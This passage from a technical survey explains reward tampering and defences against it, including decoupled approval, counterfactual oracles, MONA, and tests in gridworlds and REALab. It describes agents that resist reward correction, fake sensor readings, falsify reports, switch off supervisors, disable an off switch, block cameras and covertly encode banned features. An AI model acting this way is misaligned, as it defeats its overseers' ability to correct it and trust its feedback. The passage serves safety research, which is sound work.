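where Θ_k stands for the reward function's settings at time k. An ordinary agent would score each later state with the settings in force at that later time. The change removes the path A₁ → Θ₂ → R̂₂, because Θ₁ was fixed before the agent acted.

A longer path can remain. If the settings change, the agent's later actions will serve the new settings, and those actions affect the states that the present settings score:

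A₁ → Θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R̂₃.

One variant of the agent takes into account, when it plans, that a change to its settings would change its later actions. Another ignores this and plans as if all its later actions would serve the present settings.

The earlier rocks and diamonds example has one diamond and two rocks, and its initial settings wrongly give +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds. The table shows the score each agent gives its first move, measured per step once the objects are in place.

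| First move | What ends up in the goal area | Ordinary agent | Considers later changes | Ignores later changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits the user | The diamond | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Avoids the user | Both rocks | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Flips the diamond setting | All three | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Both variants remove the ordinary agent's reason to flip the setting. But the considering agent avoids the user, because a correction would lead it to collect the diamond, which its present settings score at −1. It protects its reward function from its designers as much as from accidents and strangers. Hibbard similarly proves that an agent that judges changes to itself by its present utility function never changes that function. The proof assumes that the agent changes itself only when the change is a strict improvement, and that the environment cannot read or write the agent's program.

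The ignoring agent scores all three moves at 2 because it expects to collect both rocks whatever happens to its settings. It therefore takes the shortest route. In the gridworld this route passes the user, who corrects the settings, and the agent then collects the diamond. If the user stood in a far corner, the agent would have no reason to go there and would keep collecting rocks. It neither resists nor seeks correction, and it accepts a mistaken or malicious change as readily as a good one.

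The choice of learning algorithm may determine which variant the designer gets. Q-learning updates its estimates as if the agent will take the best next action, while SARSA uses the action the agent actually takes. Analyses cited by Everitt and colleagues suggest that Q-learning tends to ignore later changes and that some versions of SARSA tend to take them into account.

These results assume that the reward function is *private*, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people or programs can read it, the agent may rewrite it to look more cooperative. The reward function must also score only the state of the world, not which reward function is in force. For the considering agent, the results also assume that the settings carry no information about how the world will develop. Otherwise the agent may change them just to learn from the user's reaction.

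### Learning a reward that the agent cannot influence

An agent that ignores later corrections cannot prepare for them. For example, while collecting rocks, it might push the diamond into a corner where nobody can retrieve it. To plan for corrections without resisting them, the agent can treat the reward function as something to learn.

In *direct learning*, the agent maximises R(S_t; Θ\*), where the hidden parameter Θ\* describes what the designers want. CIRL works this way. No action can change Θ\*, so no action can affect the reward through it. The agent can still influence the data it learns from, such as the user's corrections, but those data affect the reward only through the agent's later actions. Its only reason to influence them is therefore to make them more informative about Θ\*. In the rocks and diamonds example, an agent that trusts the user goes to the user first. Seeking information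 can also lead to harmful behaviour, and Everitt and colleagues mention an agent that forcibly interrogates its user.

Direct learning requires assumptions like those for the current reward function, with the user's data in place of the settings. Like any Bayesian approach to corrupt rewards, it also relies on a likelihood supplied by the designer, here the probability of each piece of data given Θ\*. This likelihood determines how the agent responds to correction. Suppose the agent is 90% sure that the user wants rocks, and the user asks for diamonds. If it assumes that users say what they want 95% of the time, it becomes 68% sure of diamonds and changes course. If it assumes 70%, it becomes only 21% sure of diamonds and goes on collecting rocks. Ignoring the user is right if the request was a mistake, but the agent cannot independently check the 70% figure.

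Taking tampered data at face value is worse still. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a chess program that can either reach a neutral position or lose, and can fix its reward sensor at any reading. It considers two possible reward functions:

| Reward function | Initial probability | Neutral position | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
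| First | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| Second | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

If the program loses and fixes the sensor at 1, only the second function fits the reading. The program can predict that it will then be certain that losing is worth 1, so it scores this plan at 1 and the neutral position at 0. It therefore loses on purpose and fixes the sensor, which makes the evidence favour the goal that is easier to satisfy.

A program that knew which readings were fake would learn nothing from this one, and would value a loss at 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3. But designers may be unable to tell from a program's internal state whether its sensor is working, so Everitt and Hutter restrict its actions instead. The program predicts each reading twice, once from what it knows about its sensor and once from its beliefs about the reward function. It may take an action only if the two predictions agree in every state the action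 could lead to. After losing with a fixed sensor, the first prediction gives a reading of 1 for certain, while the second gives it a probability of only 1/3, so the rule forbids this plan. Losing with an honest sensor is still allowed but is worth −1/3, so the program chooses the neutral position.

They prove that no permitted action gains value from the reading itself, though only for a single action followed by a single reward. The two predictions must also initially agree wherever the sensor works, which designers can arrange using a few states known to be safe. In a small simulation with ten candidate reward functions and seven reward levels, two well-chosen safe states were enough. An ordinary agent always chose a state where the sensor was stuck at its maximum, while under most settings the restricted agent could choose only states with a working sensor.

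Another design, the *counterfactual* agent, does not require specifying how likely each correction is. It maximises the reward function that the user's updates would have produced if the agent had followed a fixed safe policy. The agent's actual actions cannot change what would have happened under that policy, so it gains nothing but information by influencing the updates. In rocks and diamonds, the safe policy might be to go to the user and stay there. The agent works out that this would have led to a reward for diamonds, so it collects diamonds.

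This design works if the agent can learn how the user makes updates, and if that process would be the same under the safe policy. It can fail when a correction responds to the agent's behaviour. Suppose an owner sees the cleaning robot scratch the floor and adds a penalty for scratches. If the robot had followed a safe policy of standing still, it would not have scratched the floor and the owner would not have added the penalty, so the robot ignores the update. Both this design and direct learning can also require a lot of computation.

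Everitt and colleagues propose a safeguard that combines the two approaches. The agent learns its reward function by either of these methods but plans as if the learning process will never change, so it has no reason to stop the designers from replacing that process. If the learning goes wrong, the designers can switch to a process that always returns the current reward function, after which the agent accepts corrections as the ignoring agent does.

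### Falsified reports and hidden observations

These designs change what the agent maximises when it plans. In *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, Balogh (2026) instead changes what a learner's training signal depends on, and tests the result in models small enough to check exhaustively. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton has proposed giving AI systems "maternal instincts" towards people, and Balogh asks how a network could first learn such care from a supervising network, the "mother".

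In the main model, people ask for water and the learner has two steps to bring it. The learner can also do its own task for a separate reward. A learned score rates each action's effect on the person, with 1 for no harm, 0.2 for letting a request lapse and 0 for giving poisoned water. A veto restricts the learner to actions that score at least 0.5, or to the highest-scoring ones if none does. Balogh chose a veto because any fixed penalty fails once the reward for the learner's own task is large enough. Bringing water gives a reward of 3, so a penalty of 10 for a lapse stops working when the task's reward is more than 13.

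Balogh then gave the learner a new action, hiding, which earns a high reward but leaves the request waiting. In one version, hiding falsifies the report so that it always reads "fine". In the other, the person disappears from the learner's view just before the deadline, and nobody records the lapse. One learner trained its score on reports, and the other on changes in the person's state.

The report-trained learner hid at almost every step. With falsified reports, it caused 0.264 harmful events per step, 22 times the unavoidable level of 0.012, while the reported harm was zero. With the hidden person, unobserved lapses accounted for 0.240 events per step. The state-based learner stayed at the unavoidable level. The results were the same whether hiding was available from the start or only after training.

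The state-based learner had considerable help, because it received a correct model of the ordinary actions and its rules already counted a request that disappears without any water being delivered as a lapse. That rule exposes a hidden person but would not expose a faked delivery. Balogh accepts that a learner able to fake one would defeat the method, and suggests using the recipient's thanks as evidence instead.

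Some training signals mix both sources. Suppose a share f comes from reports that always give a score of 1, and the rest from the person's true state. An action whose correct score is ℓ then ends up with a learned score of

(1 − f)ℓ + f.

The veto fails when this reaches 0.5, which happens at f = 3/8 for a lapse (ℓ = 0.2) and at f = 1/2 for poisoning (ℓ = 0). A trained network matched these thresholds to within 0.003.

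The fractions depend on the grades and cut-off that Balogh chose. With a cut-off of 0.9, the veto would still block lapses when the share of false reports was as high as 7/8. But at that cut-off, if the false reports always gave 0 instead of 1, a share of just over 1/10 would be enough to block harmless actions.

In a further test, the veto held for all 1,500 updates at f = 0.35, but at f = 0.4 it began to permit lapses after 27 updates. In the runs where the veto failed, wrong choices took another 129 to 535 updates to exceed one in a thousand, because the policy first had to learn which choices the veto no longer blocked. A designer who watched only for harm would therefore have noticed the failure late.

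The veto does not protect the supervisor from being switched off. In a separate test, the learner could switch the mother off during training and then pursue its own reward without interruption. Under Balogh's settings, the learner gains by switching her off unless bringing water earns at least 0.82 times as much as a step of its own task. When water earned 3 and the task 6, the learner in all five runs frequently switched off a mother who ended the episode after each harmful proposal. It almost never switched off a mother who corrected mistakes by doing the work herself, but it did not learn to help under her.

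## Separating the action evaluated from the action taken

Most of the designs so far assume an agent that plans and a designer who chooses the goal of its plans. Many deep reinforcement learning agents instead repeat whatever actions earned high reward. In the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah gives the example of an assistant that stores its user's satisfaction ratings in a file and learns from the file. If it judged its plans by its current reward function, it would see no benefit in overwriting the file. An ordinary learner gets its feedback only after acting, so if it overwrites the file with full marks, it learns from those marks.

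One remedy is for the agent to describe each action and wait for a supervisor's rating before acting, so that the action cannot corrupt its own rating. But the supervisor then has to keep up with every step. Uesato and colleagues' *decoupled approval* gives similar protection without the wait. At each step, the agent samples one action to take and, independently, one to ask about, and it learns only from the rating of the second.

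### The algorithm

The agent works in a corrupt feedback MDP in which it queries actions and receives approval as feedback. The supervisor's approval φ(s, k) is a rating of action k in state s that already reflects the action's later consequences. The agent therefore only has to pick the action with the highest current approval, which standard algorithms do when γ is set to 0. A policy that picks this action in every state is *approval-optimal*.

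A short-sighted agent can still gain from tampering that pays at once, so it also needs decoupling.

In the policy-gradient version, the policy π_θ depends on adjustable numbers θ, such as the weights of a neural network. Each step goes as follows:

1. Observe the state s.
2. Draw an action a from π_θ(s). Independently, draw a query k from the same probabilities.
3. Take action a, which moves the world to a new state s′.
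4. Receive the observed approval of the query, D̂ = C(s′, k, φ(s, k)).
5. Update the policy: θ ← θ + αD̂ ∇log π_θ(k | s).

Here α is a step size, and ∇log π_θ(k | s) is the direction to move θ to make k more likely. The action a does not appear in the update, although it may have corrupted D̂. If the agent always asked about the action it took (k = a), the update would be an ordinary policy gradient.

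### Why the corruption cancels

The proof assumes the additive, query-independent corruption described earlier, C(s, k, d) = d + c_s. The action taken can change the offset, but the query cannot.

Under this assumption, the expected update is proportional to

E[φ(s, k) ∇log π_θ(k | s)] + E[c_{s′} ∇log π_θ(k | s)].

The first term is the update the agent would get without corruption. In the second term, the offset depends on a and the gradient depends on k. Since the agent draws a and k independently, the term equals E[c_{s′}] × E[∇log π_θ(k | s)]. The last factor is zero, because the probabilities always add up to 1:

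Σ_k π_θ(k | s) ∇log π_θ(k | s) = Σ_k ∇π_θ(k | s) = ∇1 = 0.

Only the uncorrupted update remains. In an ordinary learner, k = a, so the offset and gradient depend on the same action and the second term does not split.

Suppose an agent can either work honestly, which has an approval of 1, or tamper, which has an approval of 0 but adds 10 to whatever feedback arrives.

| Action taken | Action asked about | Observed approval |
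|---|---|---|
| Work | Work | 1 |
| Work | Tampering | 0 |
| Tampering | Work | 11 |
| Tampering | Tampering | 10 |

An ordinary learner receives feedback only from the first and last rows, which give 10 for tampering and 1 for work, so it learns to tamper. A decoupled learner that tampers half the time receives feedback from all four rows equally often. Its feedback averages 5 for queries about tampering and 6 for queries about work. If it tampers with probability p, the averages are 10p and 1 + 10p, so work always scores higher by the true difference of 1.

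The result holds on average, but a single update can point the wrong way. If the policy has one parameter, the log-odds of tampering, and p is ½, the corruption makes the standard deviation of the updates about 15 times as large, so the agent would need about 220 times as many steps to estimate the right direction with the same precision.

### A correlation between actions and queries

The Q-learning version keeps an estimate Q(s, k) of the approval of each action in each state. The agent again draws its action and its query separately, usually choosing the one with the highest estimate and sometimes a random one. It then moves the estimate for the query towards the observed approval:

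Q(s, k) ← (1 − α)Q(s, k) + αD̂, where α = α₀/(M(s) π_K(k | s)).

M(s) is the number of visits to the state, π_K(k | s) is the probability of asking about k, and α₀ is a constant. Dividing by π_K(k | s) is the *importance-sampling correction*. An action that the agent asks about a tenth as often gets steps ten times as large. The agent keeps asking about every action often enough that α never exceeds 1.

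Uesato and colleagues found that without the correction, Q-learning can settle on tampering in the example above, even though the action cannot favour one query over another. When the estimate for tampering is higher, the agent usually tampers, so most ratings are 10 too high and the estimates move towards 10 for tampering and 11 for work. The estimate for work rises slowly because the agent rarely asks about work. When it finally overtakes the estimate for tampering, the agent switches to working and to asking about work. The bonus disappears, and the estimate for work quickly falls back below the estimate for tampering, which stays near 10 because the agent now rarely updates it.

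The action and the query are independent given the current policy, but they are correlated over the whole of training because both depend on the policy as it changes. Statisticians call this *confounding*, and here it means that the agent mostly queries about tampering during periods when it also tampers.

With the correction, the expected change in each estimate per visit is

(α₀/M(s)) × (φ(s, k) + E[c_{s′}] − Q(s, k)).

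The expected offset is the same for every query, so it shifts all the estimates together. Uesato and colleagues prove that the difference between any two estimates converges to the true difference in approval. The policy gradient needs no added correction because ∇log π equals ∇π/π, which already divides by the probability of the query.

Each version of Q-learning ran 100 times on this example from random starting estimates. With the correction, the estimates favoured work on more than 80% of steps in 98 runs. Without it, this happened in 15 runs, and with ordinary Q-learning on approval it never happened. The decoupled policy gradient reached that level in 95 runs. In the other five, it started so far towards tampering that it never explored enough to recover. In a broader test on 1,000 random problems with ten states and four actions, the decoupled policy gradient always reached at least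 80% of the approver's return, while the ordinary policy gradient did so in 35% of the problems.

### Incentives of a learning process

The two versions of Q-learning receive feedback from the same supervisor about the same kind of query, but only one learns to work. A designer who specified the utility function as "maximise the approval of the query" would miss this difference. This is mainly why Uesato and colleagues analyse the learning algorithm as a random process rather than assuming a utility function, as a causal influence diagram does. Deep learning systems also often combine several losses and side tasks, which makes it hard to say what single quantity they maximise.

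They define two kinds of incentive. An algorithm has *aligned convergence incentives* if its policy converges to an approval-optimal one with probability 1. It has *aligned update incentives* if, in every state and at every step, the expected new value of θ gives at least as much expected approval in that state as the old one.

The convergence proof for Q-learning assumes that the agent keeps a separate estimate for every state and action. The proof that policy-gradient updates are aligned assumes a policy that mixes two fixed strategies, with one number controlling the mixture. Expected approval then always rises as that number moves in one direction, so a large step cannot overshoot. The equality of expected updates holds much more widely, but it guarantees the best policy only if expected approval is concave in θ, which it usually is not for a neural network.

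Neither definition covers what a trained network does in unfamiliar situations. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* raises a related worry about models that understand how people use their self-assessments. Such a model might inflate the grades it gives itself to influence whether its developers deploy it, even if those grades are never part of its reward.

### Tampering that favours itself

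Now suppose the 10 is added only when the agent tampers and also asks about tampering. For example, an assistant might persuade its user that this kind of persuasion is helpful, which raises only the rating of persuasion. Queries about work then average 1, and queries about tampering average 10p. Once p exceeds 10%, the expected update makes tampering more likely, which raises its average rating further. An agent that starts with a 5% chance of tampering is pushed towards work, while one that starts at 20% learns to tamper. With a bonus of 1,000, the threshold falls to 0.1%.

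Uesato and colleagues call such actions *self-aggrandising*, and their assumption rules them out. They suggest that a guarantee might still hold if the agent is unlikely enough to choose these actions at each step, but leave the proof to future work. The example partly supports this suggestion. A small p keeps the expected update in the right direction, but a run of unlucky updates could still push p above the threshold.

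Other violations do less harm. If tampering overwrites every rating with 10, queries about work average 10p + (1 − p) and queries about tampering average 10p. Work's average is higher by 1 − p, so learning slows as tampering becomes more common but still favors work. The same applies to faults like the short circuit in the shower, as long as the fault ends when the robot leaves.

If one act of tampering permanently overwrites all later ratings, however, the agent can learn nothing more. Shah points out that the experiments restore the environment after each episode, whereas the change may be permanent when an agent rewrites its reward code. Decoupling stops the agent from being rewarded for tampering it has tried, but doesn't prevent the first attempt. Shah expects decoupling to help more with future systems that reason about their actions in advance, since these might never try tampering.

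### What the supervisor has to know

The supervisor does not have to recognise tampering. When the assistant asks about overwriting the ratings file, the user only has to see that this would not help with the assistant's job. Uesato and colleagues call such a supervisor *tampering-agnostic*. Penalising detected tampering instead would give the agent a reason to look for tampering that the detector misses. However, an agent with a tampering-agnostic supervisor has no reason to avoid corrupting its feedback by accident.

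In other ways the method demands more of people than ordinary ratings do. The supervisor often has to judge an action the agent did not take, which means imagining its result. They also have to foresee long-term consequences well enough that choosing the highest-rated action at every step leads to the highest true return. In the experiments, a neural network trained on uncorrupted true rewards supplied the approval. A designer with secure access to those rewards would hardly need the method, so the experiments test the learning algorithm but not whether people could give such ratings.

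Even an expert's ratings can be wrong for a learner. A narrow path beside a cliff may be the best route for an expert who never slips, but a bad one for a robot that still does. Approval of an action should ideally reflect what the agent will actually do afterward, so the supervisor would have to revise their ratings as the agent improves.

People can rate a high-level action such as "go to the kitchen" more easily than a voltage sent to a motor. But a single high-level action can set off a long sequence of movements, which leaves room to tamper within one step. Choosing actions that are easier to rate therefore makes decoupling more necessary.

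### Approval direction and counterfactual oracles

Decoupled approval builds on Paul Christiano's 2014 proposal of *approval-directed agents*. Such an agent takes the action it expects its overseer to rate most highly, and it may learn from ratings of actions it did not take. Uesato and colleagues add a rule that samples the actions to be rated from the agent's own policy, independently of the actions it takes. The overseer therefore mostly rates actions the agent is likely to take. Feedback about randomly chosen states, as in the observation graphs of Everitt and colleagues, separates evaluation further from the agent's behavior but uses many ratings on states the agent may never visit.

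A *counterfactual oracle* separates influence from evaluation in another way. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, consider a system that only answers questions but could still manipulate people through its answers. Occasionally, at random, an *erasure event* hides the answer from everyone, and an automatic system later scores the hidden answer against what happened. Otherwise, people read the answer, and the oracle gets a reward of 0 whatever it wrote.

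Let F be the quantity to predict, o the answer, and I equal to 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise. The reward is

I × S(F, o),

where S is a scoring rule such as −(F − o)², which is highest on average when o is the mean of F. The oracle therefore does best by giving the mean of F in the case where nobody reads its answer. It gains nothing from answers that make themselves come true.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 after a published prediction of 6. The network's error on hidden predictions fell to zero, but its published predictions stayed wrong. An oracle scored on published predictions could have been right by predicting 10.5 for that company.

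The oracle's protection does not depend on how a published answer would change the world, so it needs no assumption about additive offsets. It does need a scoring system that the hidden answer cannot corrupt. The oracle learns only from erasures, so if these happen once in 100 questions, it gets one training example per 100 answers, while a decoupled learner gets a rating at every step. After an erasure, people must not ask a second oracle the same question, because the first would then predict a world in which they read the second's answer.

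*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams (2019)* represents the oracle with two copies of the world, one where people read the answer and one where they don't. Only the second copy has a path to the reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the first. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems (2021)* moves the erasures into the model the oracle plans with, so they never happen in the real world.

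### Approval that depends on outcomes

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a later method, keeps the short-sighted optimisation and the far-sighted approval, but the overseer usually rates the action the agent takes. It is designed to prevent multi-step exploits, including ones the overseer would not notice. The overseer rates each step by how useful it seems for the future, without seeing what it leads to, and the agent maximises only the reward for that step. In a causal influence diagram, the agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, but it can still have an incentive to mislead the overseer about the present step. Decoupling tries to remove that incentive.

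One of their experiments shows that separating the evaluation from the agent's later behaviour is not always enough. A language model summarised a loan application and then decided on it from the summary alone. It was not supposed to use the applicant's nationality, even though nationality perfectly predicted the correct decision in the artificial data. Under ordinary training, but not under MONA, the model learned to covertly encode the nationality in its summaries, for example by describing the finances of equally qualified applicants more or less favourably.

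The researchers then had a frozen copy of a model make the decision from each summary and used its score as the approval for the summary. They describe this as conceptually related to decoupled approval, because the model in training no longer made the decision that determined its approval. The hidden signals still returned, because the model in training learned to express nationality through the summary's tone and the frozen model responded to that tone. Independent sampling removes one link between an action and its rating, but it cannot correct a rating that rewards the wrong outcome.

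Farquhar and colleagues recommend approval based on what the overseer predicts, and they rank the alternatives by how much they depend on real outcomes. The alternative that depends on them most has the overseer play out the whole task and reward the result, which is ordinary reinforcement learning. Relying on prediction is safer, but an agent that learns only from what its overseer can foresee would probably never find a move like AlphaGo's 37th in its second game against Lee Sedol, which baffled experts at the time. The method also doesn't prevent exploits that fit into one step, such as code that returns the expected test outputs.

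*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested learned approval in a gridworld where an agent should push one box into a hole, but can block a camera and score twice. In the original results, ordinary training led to this exploit 91.5% of the time, while MONA with exact approval led to the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time. Heath replaced the exact approval with two trained classifiers, one predicting intended behaviour and the other predicting the exploit, and rewarded the difference. The best version never used the exploit, but it did the task only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, so it may have avoided the exploit only because it had not yet learned to do much at all.

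## Testing agents in simulated environments that allow tampering

A proof about tampering covers only agents that meet its assumptions. To see what a particular learning program does, the designer can run it in a simulation where it can tamper. The simulation has to compute the true reward R without showing it to the agent, and the agent's feedback has to pass through something the agent can physically disturb. The designer measures corruption by comparing the feedback sent with the feedback received. A second agent, trained on secure feedback, provides a baseline for how well an agent can do the task and how much corruption happens by accident.

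An agent with a low true reward may have learned to tamper or may have learned nothing, and only the measure of corruption can distinguish the two. The true reward is also needed to tell whether an agent that doesn't tamper is doing the task. Heath's best camera agent, for example, never used the exploit but rarely did the task.

### Gridworlds with a hidden score

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents nine small environments, each with a reward that the agent sees and a *performance function* that it doesn't. In five of them the two differ, so the performance function corresponds to R and the visible reward to R̂.

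The tomato-watering task is the closest to input tampering. The agent waters plants by walking over them, and at every step each plant has a 3% chance of drying out. R̂ counts the plants that look watered, and R counts the plants that are watered. If the agent steps onto the one tile that holds a bucket, it puts the bucket over its head and every plant looks watered. If it stays there for 50 steps, it observes a full score throughout, while a plant that started out wet has only a 22% chance of never drying out.

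Another task is a small version of the boat race, in which the agent earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the right direction. It can therefore collect points by stepping back and forth over one arrow, while the hidden score measures its progress round the track. In the *absent supervisor* task, taking a shortcut carries a 30-point penalty. The hidden score always includes this penalty, but the agent's reward includes it only when a supervisor is present, which is in half of all episodes.

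In another task, which has an off switch, the direct route to the goal crosses a tile that freezes the agent in half of all episodes, and a longer route passes a button that disables the freezing. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses this task, gives the routes as 8 and 12 steps. Reaching the goal earns 50 points and each step subtracts 1, so the direct route earns 42 if the agent isn't frozen. A frozen agent keeps losing a point per step until the episode ends after 100 steps, which leaves it with −100. The direct route therefore averages −29, while the route past the button always earns 38. The hidden score ignores frozen episodes and rates the routes at 42 and 38. Disabling the switch raises the agent's average visible reward by 67 points and lowers its hidden score by only 4, so someone who looks only at the size of the hidden loss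 could easily overlook the tampering.

Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms, A2C (a policy-gradient method) and Rainbow (a form of Q-learning), for a million steps each. They ran each algorithm 20 times and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. Both algorithms earned high visible rewards but low hidden scores. The agents stayed under the bucket, moved back and forth on the arrows, and took the shortcut when the supervisor was absent.

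In the off-switch environment, A2C learned to press the button that disables the switch, while Rainbow was indifferent to pressing it. Rainbow was indifferent because Q-learning values each action as if the agent will act well afterwards, regardless of interruptions. The same property hurt Rainbow in another environment, where a flask of whisky is worth 5 points but makes 90% of the agent's later actions random. Rainbow drank the whisky, but a version that used the SARSA update, which accounts for how the agent will actually behave, learned to walk around the flask.

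One can object that the tomato test is unfair because nothing in the agent's data distinguishes the bucket from a sprinkler that really waters every plant. This is the twin-worlds problem from the no-free-lunch theorem. Leike and colleagues accept that a plain reward maximiser cannot pass. They intend the tasks for agents with additional features, such as a general preference for reversible actions or advice from people. To keep the test valid, nobody may give the agent feedback on its behaviour in the evaluation environment, and a designer who tunes an agent to the hidden score has not made progress.

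### Feedback stored in movable blocks

The programmers added the bucket as a special rule so that the agent could tamper. Kumar and colleagues wanted tampering to follow from ordinary physics. Their platform, REALab, is a three-dimensional world built on the game engine Unity and has no reward channel. The agent receives all feedback through *registers*, objects that store a number in some physical property.

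The main kind of register consists of two blocks, and its value is the distance between them along one axis. Suppose the base block is at position 0. To send a reward of 1, the simulation puts the second block at position 1, and the agent reads 1. If the agent pushes the second block, the reading is wrong only until the next message repositions that block. If it pushes the base block to −20, the reading becomes 21, and every later reading is also 20 too high because the simulation still places the second block relative to the base's original position.

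A *feedback provider* stands in for a supervisor and computes the feedback to send to the agent. It may read *meters* that measure the true state of the simulation, such as the agent's score, but their readings also pass through movable objects. For ordinary rewards, the provider reads the score, subtracts the previous score and sends the difference. The agent can corrupt either the score reading or the resulting reward.

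Other registers can hold a demonstrated action or a rating, so designers can compare different kinds of feedback on the same task. Kumar and colleagues measure corruption as the difference between the number the provider writes to a register and the number the agent reads from it.

### The Unlock Door experiment

In 2020, Uesato and colleagues used REALab to test decoupled approval, in which the agent learns from ratings of actions that it samples separately from the ones it takes. In the Unlock Door task, a large room contains small apples worth 1 each. Standing on a sensor opens a door to another room with a large apple, which is worth 10 and ends the episode. The best plan is to collect the small apples before taking the large one.

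An episode counted as tampering if the true and observed feedback differed by more than 10 at any point. The results are averages over two training runs per design, measured over 5,000 episodes after training.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard learning from rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning without the importance-sampling correction | 19% | 10.2 |
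| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Baseline with secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

The last row shows why a test needs a baseline. The secure agent gained nothing from moving the blocks, yet it disturbed them in 6% of episodes, presumably by bumping into them on its way to the apples. The decoupled policy gradient disturbed them at the same rate, so these figures show no sign that it tampered for reward. Without the baseline, a reader might have taken the decoupled policy gradient's 6% for a small remaining incentive to tamper.

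The standard agent went straight to the blocks and ignored the apples. Its returns were on a scale roughly 300 times the secure agent's, but its true return was 1.0. The agents that learned from approval of their own actions are short-sighted, so they had no reason to detour to the blocks. They gathered apples until their route happened to pass a register, which they then picked up.

Short-sightedness therefore accounts for most of the fall in tampering, from 78% to 18% with policy gradients, and decoupling accounts for the rest. The evidence for decoupling is the 12-point gap in tampering rates, which is unlikely to be due to chance because these agents' rates varied by less than 3% between runs. Their returns of 13.4 and 13.7 are too close to tell apart, since returns could vary by almost 1. The standard agent's tampering rate was much less stable, varying by 20% across three runs.

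Penalising detected tampering did not prevent it: a standard agent trained with such a penalty tampered in 84% of episodes.

Imitation gave a less clear result. Agents that received demonstrations over a secure channel tampered in 8% of episodes and had a return of 14.0. Agents that received demonstrations through the blocks did considerably worse, which Uesato and colleagues attribute largely to how they built the registers. In principle, an imitator could jam the register so that the demonstrated action never changed and was easy to copy, but Kumar and colleagues saw no sign of this.

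The blocks suit decoupled approval because moving one shifts the feedback by the same amount whichever action the agent asks about, as the method's proofs assume. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their registers cannot permanently raise the feedback for particular actions only. The experiment therefore does not test the self-aggrandising actions that would defeat the method.

### A camera that the agent can block

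Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA, their combination of short-sighted optimisation and far-sighted approval, in a four-by-four grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. Each box pushed into the hole adds 1 to the observed reward, and each step subtracts 0.01. The episode ends when the camera detects a box entering the hole, so the agent is supposed to deliver only one. But it can block the camera's view with one box, push the other into the hole undetected, and then push in the first.

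The reward for a second box equals the penalty for 100 steps, and episodes last at most 50, so blocking the camera increases the reward the agent receives whenever it has time to deliver the second box. The true reward is +1 for the first box and −1 for the second. An agent that delivers both has a true total slightly below 0, compared with slightly below 1 for the intended behaviour of delivering only one.

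Farquhar and colleagues varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised. With a horizon of one step, which is MONA, the agent delivered one box and stopped. With longer horizons, it learned to block the camera. They then added random noise to the approval to imitate an overseer with poor judgement. The agent now needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but even with heavy noise, there was some horizon at which it performed well without blocking the camera. Agents with very noisy approval blocked the camera more than agents with no approval. When blocking the camera required more boxes, and so more steps, longer horizons became safe.

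These results could have two explanations. Short-sighted training might remove the reward for blocking the camera, or it might only keep the agent from ever trying it. To test which was right, the researchers started MONA training from a policy that always used the exploit. The agent unlearned the exploit and learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as training from scratch took. Since the agent already knew the exploit, changed incentives must have made it stop.

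MONA's approval came from a policy that the researchers had computed using the true reward, so, as in REALab, they tested the learning rule under an overseer with privileged knowledge. They also prove that MONA does at least as well as an expert if the approval is the expert's own exact estimate of future reward and the optimisation is perfect.

### An exploit that was missing from the search

Designers sometimes use an automated search to choose the reward. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) tested whether a reward found this way would withstand a form of tampering absent during the search.

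The agent had to find a key and open a door in a small grid. Besides the task reward, it received an *intrinsic reward* for meeting four needs: seeing something new, picking up an object, dropping one, and opening or closing a door. Each need h_k starts at 0.5 and falls when the matching event occurs. With weights w_k, the total drive is

V = Σ w_k h_k²,

and the intrinsic reward at each step is the amount by which V falls. The search tried 120 settings of the weights and other parameters. The selected setting helped the agent learn, including on a task that the search had never used.

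Metoyer then retrained agents with one extra free action that resets all four needs to zero. The selected weights are 0.554, 0.632, 0.966 and 0.406, so V starts at about 0.64, and taking the action at the first step gives the agent that full amount as reward at once. Because this reward is positive, Metoyer predicted before the test that learning would collapse.

| Measure | Without the reset | With the reset |
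|---|---|---|
| Mean success rate over training | 0.83 | 0.14 |
| Training runs that solved the task | 20 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Intrinsic reward per episode | 0.592 | 0.637 |

The intrinsic reward barely changed. Its total over an episode equals the starting value of V minus the final value, so it can never exceed 0.64, and agents without the reset already came close to that limit by doing useful things. A designer who monitored only this reward would have seen a slight improvement.

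Counting presses would also have been misleading, because the agents would seem to avoid the button late in training. They pressed more often than chance early in training, but later pressed on only 7.9% of steps, while an agent choosing at random among the seven actions would press on 14.3%. However, one press is enough to empty every need, and an agent that presses on 7.9% of steps, independently each time, has a 92% chance of pressing at least once in 30 steps. Three of the four needs never grow back, so after a press the agent gets no intrinsic reward for picking up the key or opening the door.

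Losing the guidance probably explains much of the collapse, though not all of it. Agents trained on the task reward alone averaged 0.29, so the others should have fallen to about that level, but they fell to 0.14. The two groups used different random seeds, and Metoyer had not planned a formal test of the difference.

A search can reject a reward only for failures that occur in its test environments, so searching more candidates would not have helped. Metoyer recommends making those environments include the exploits that the designer can foresee.

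### Language models

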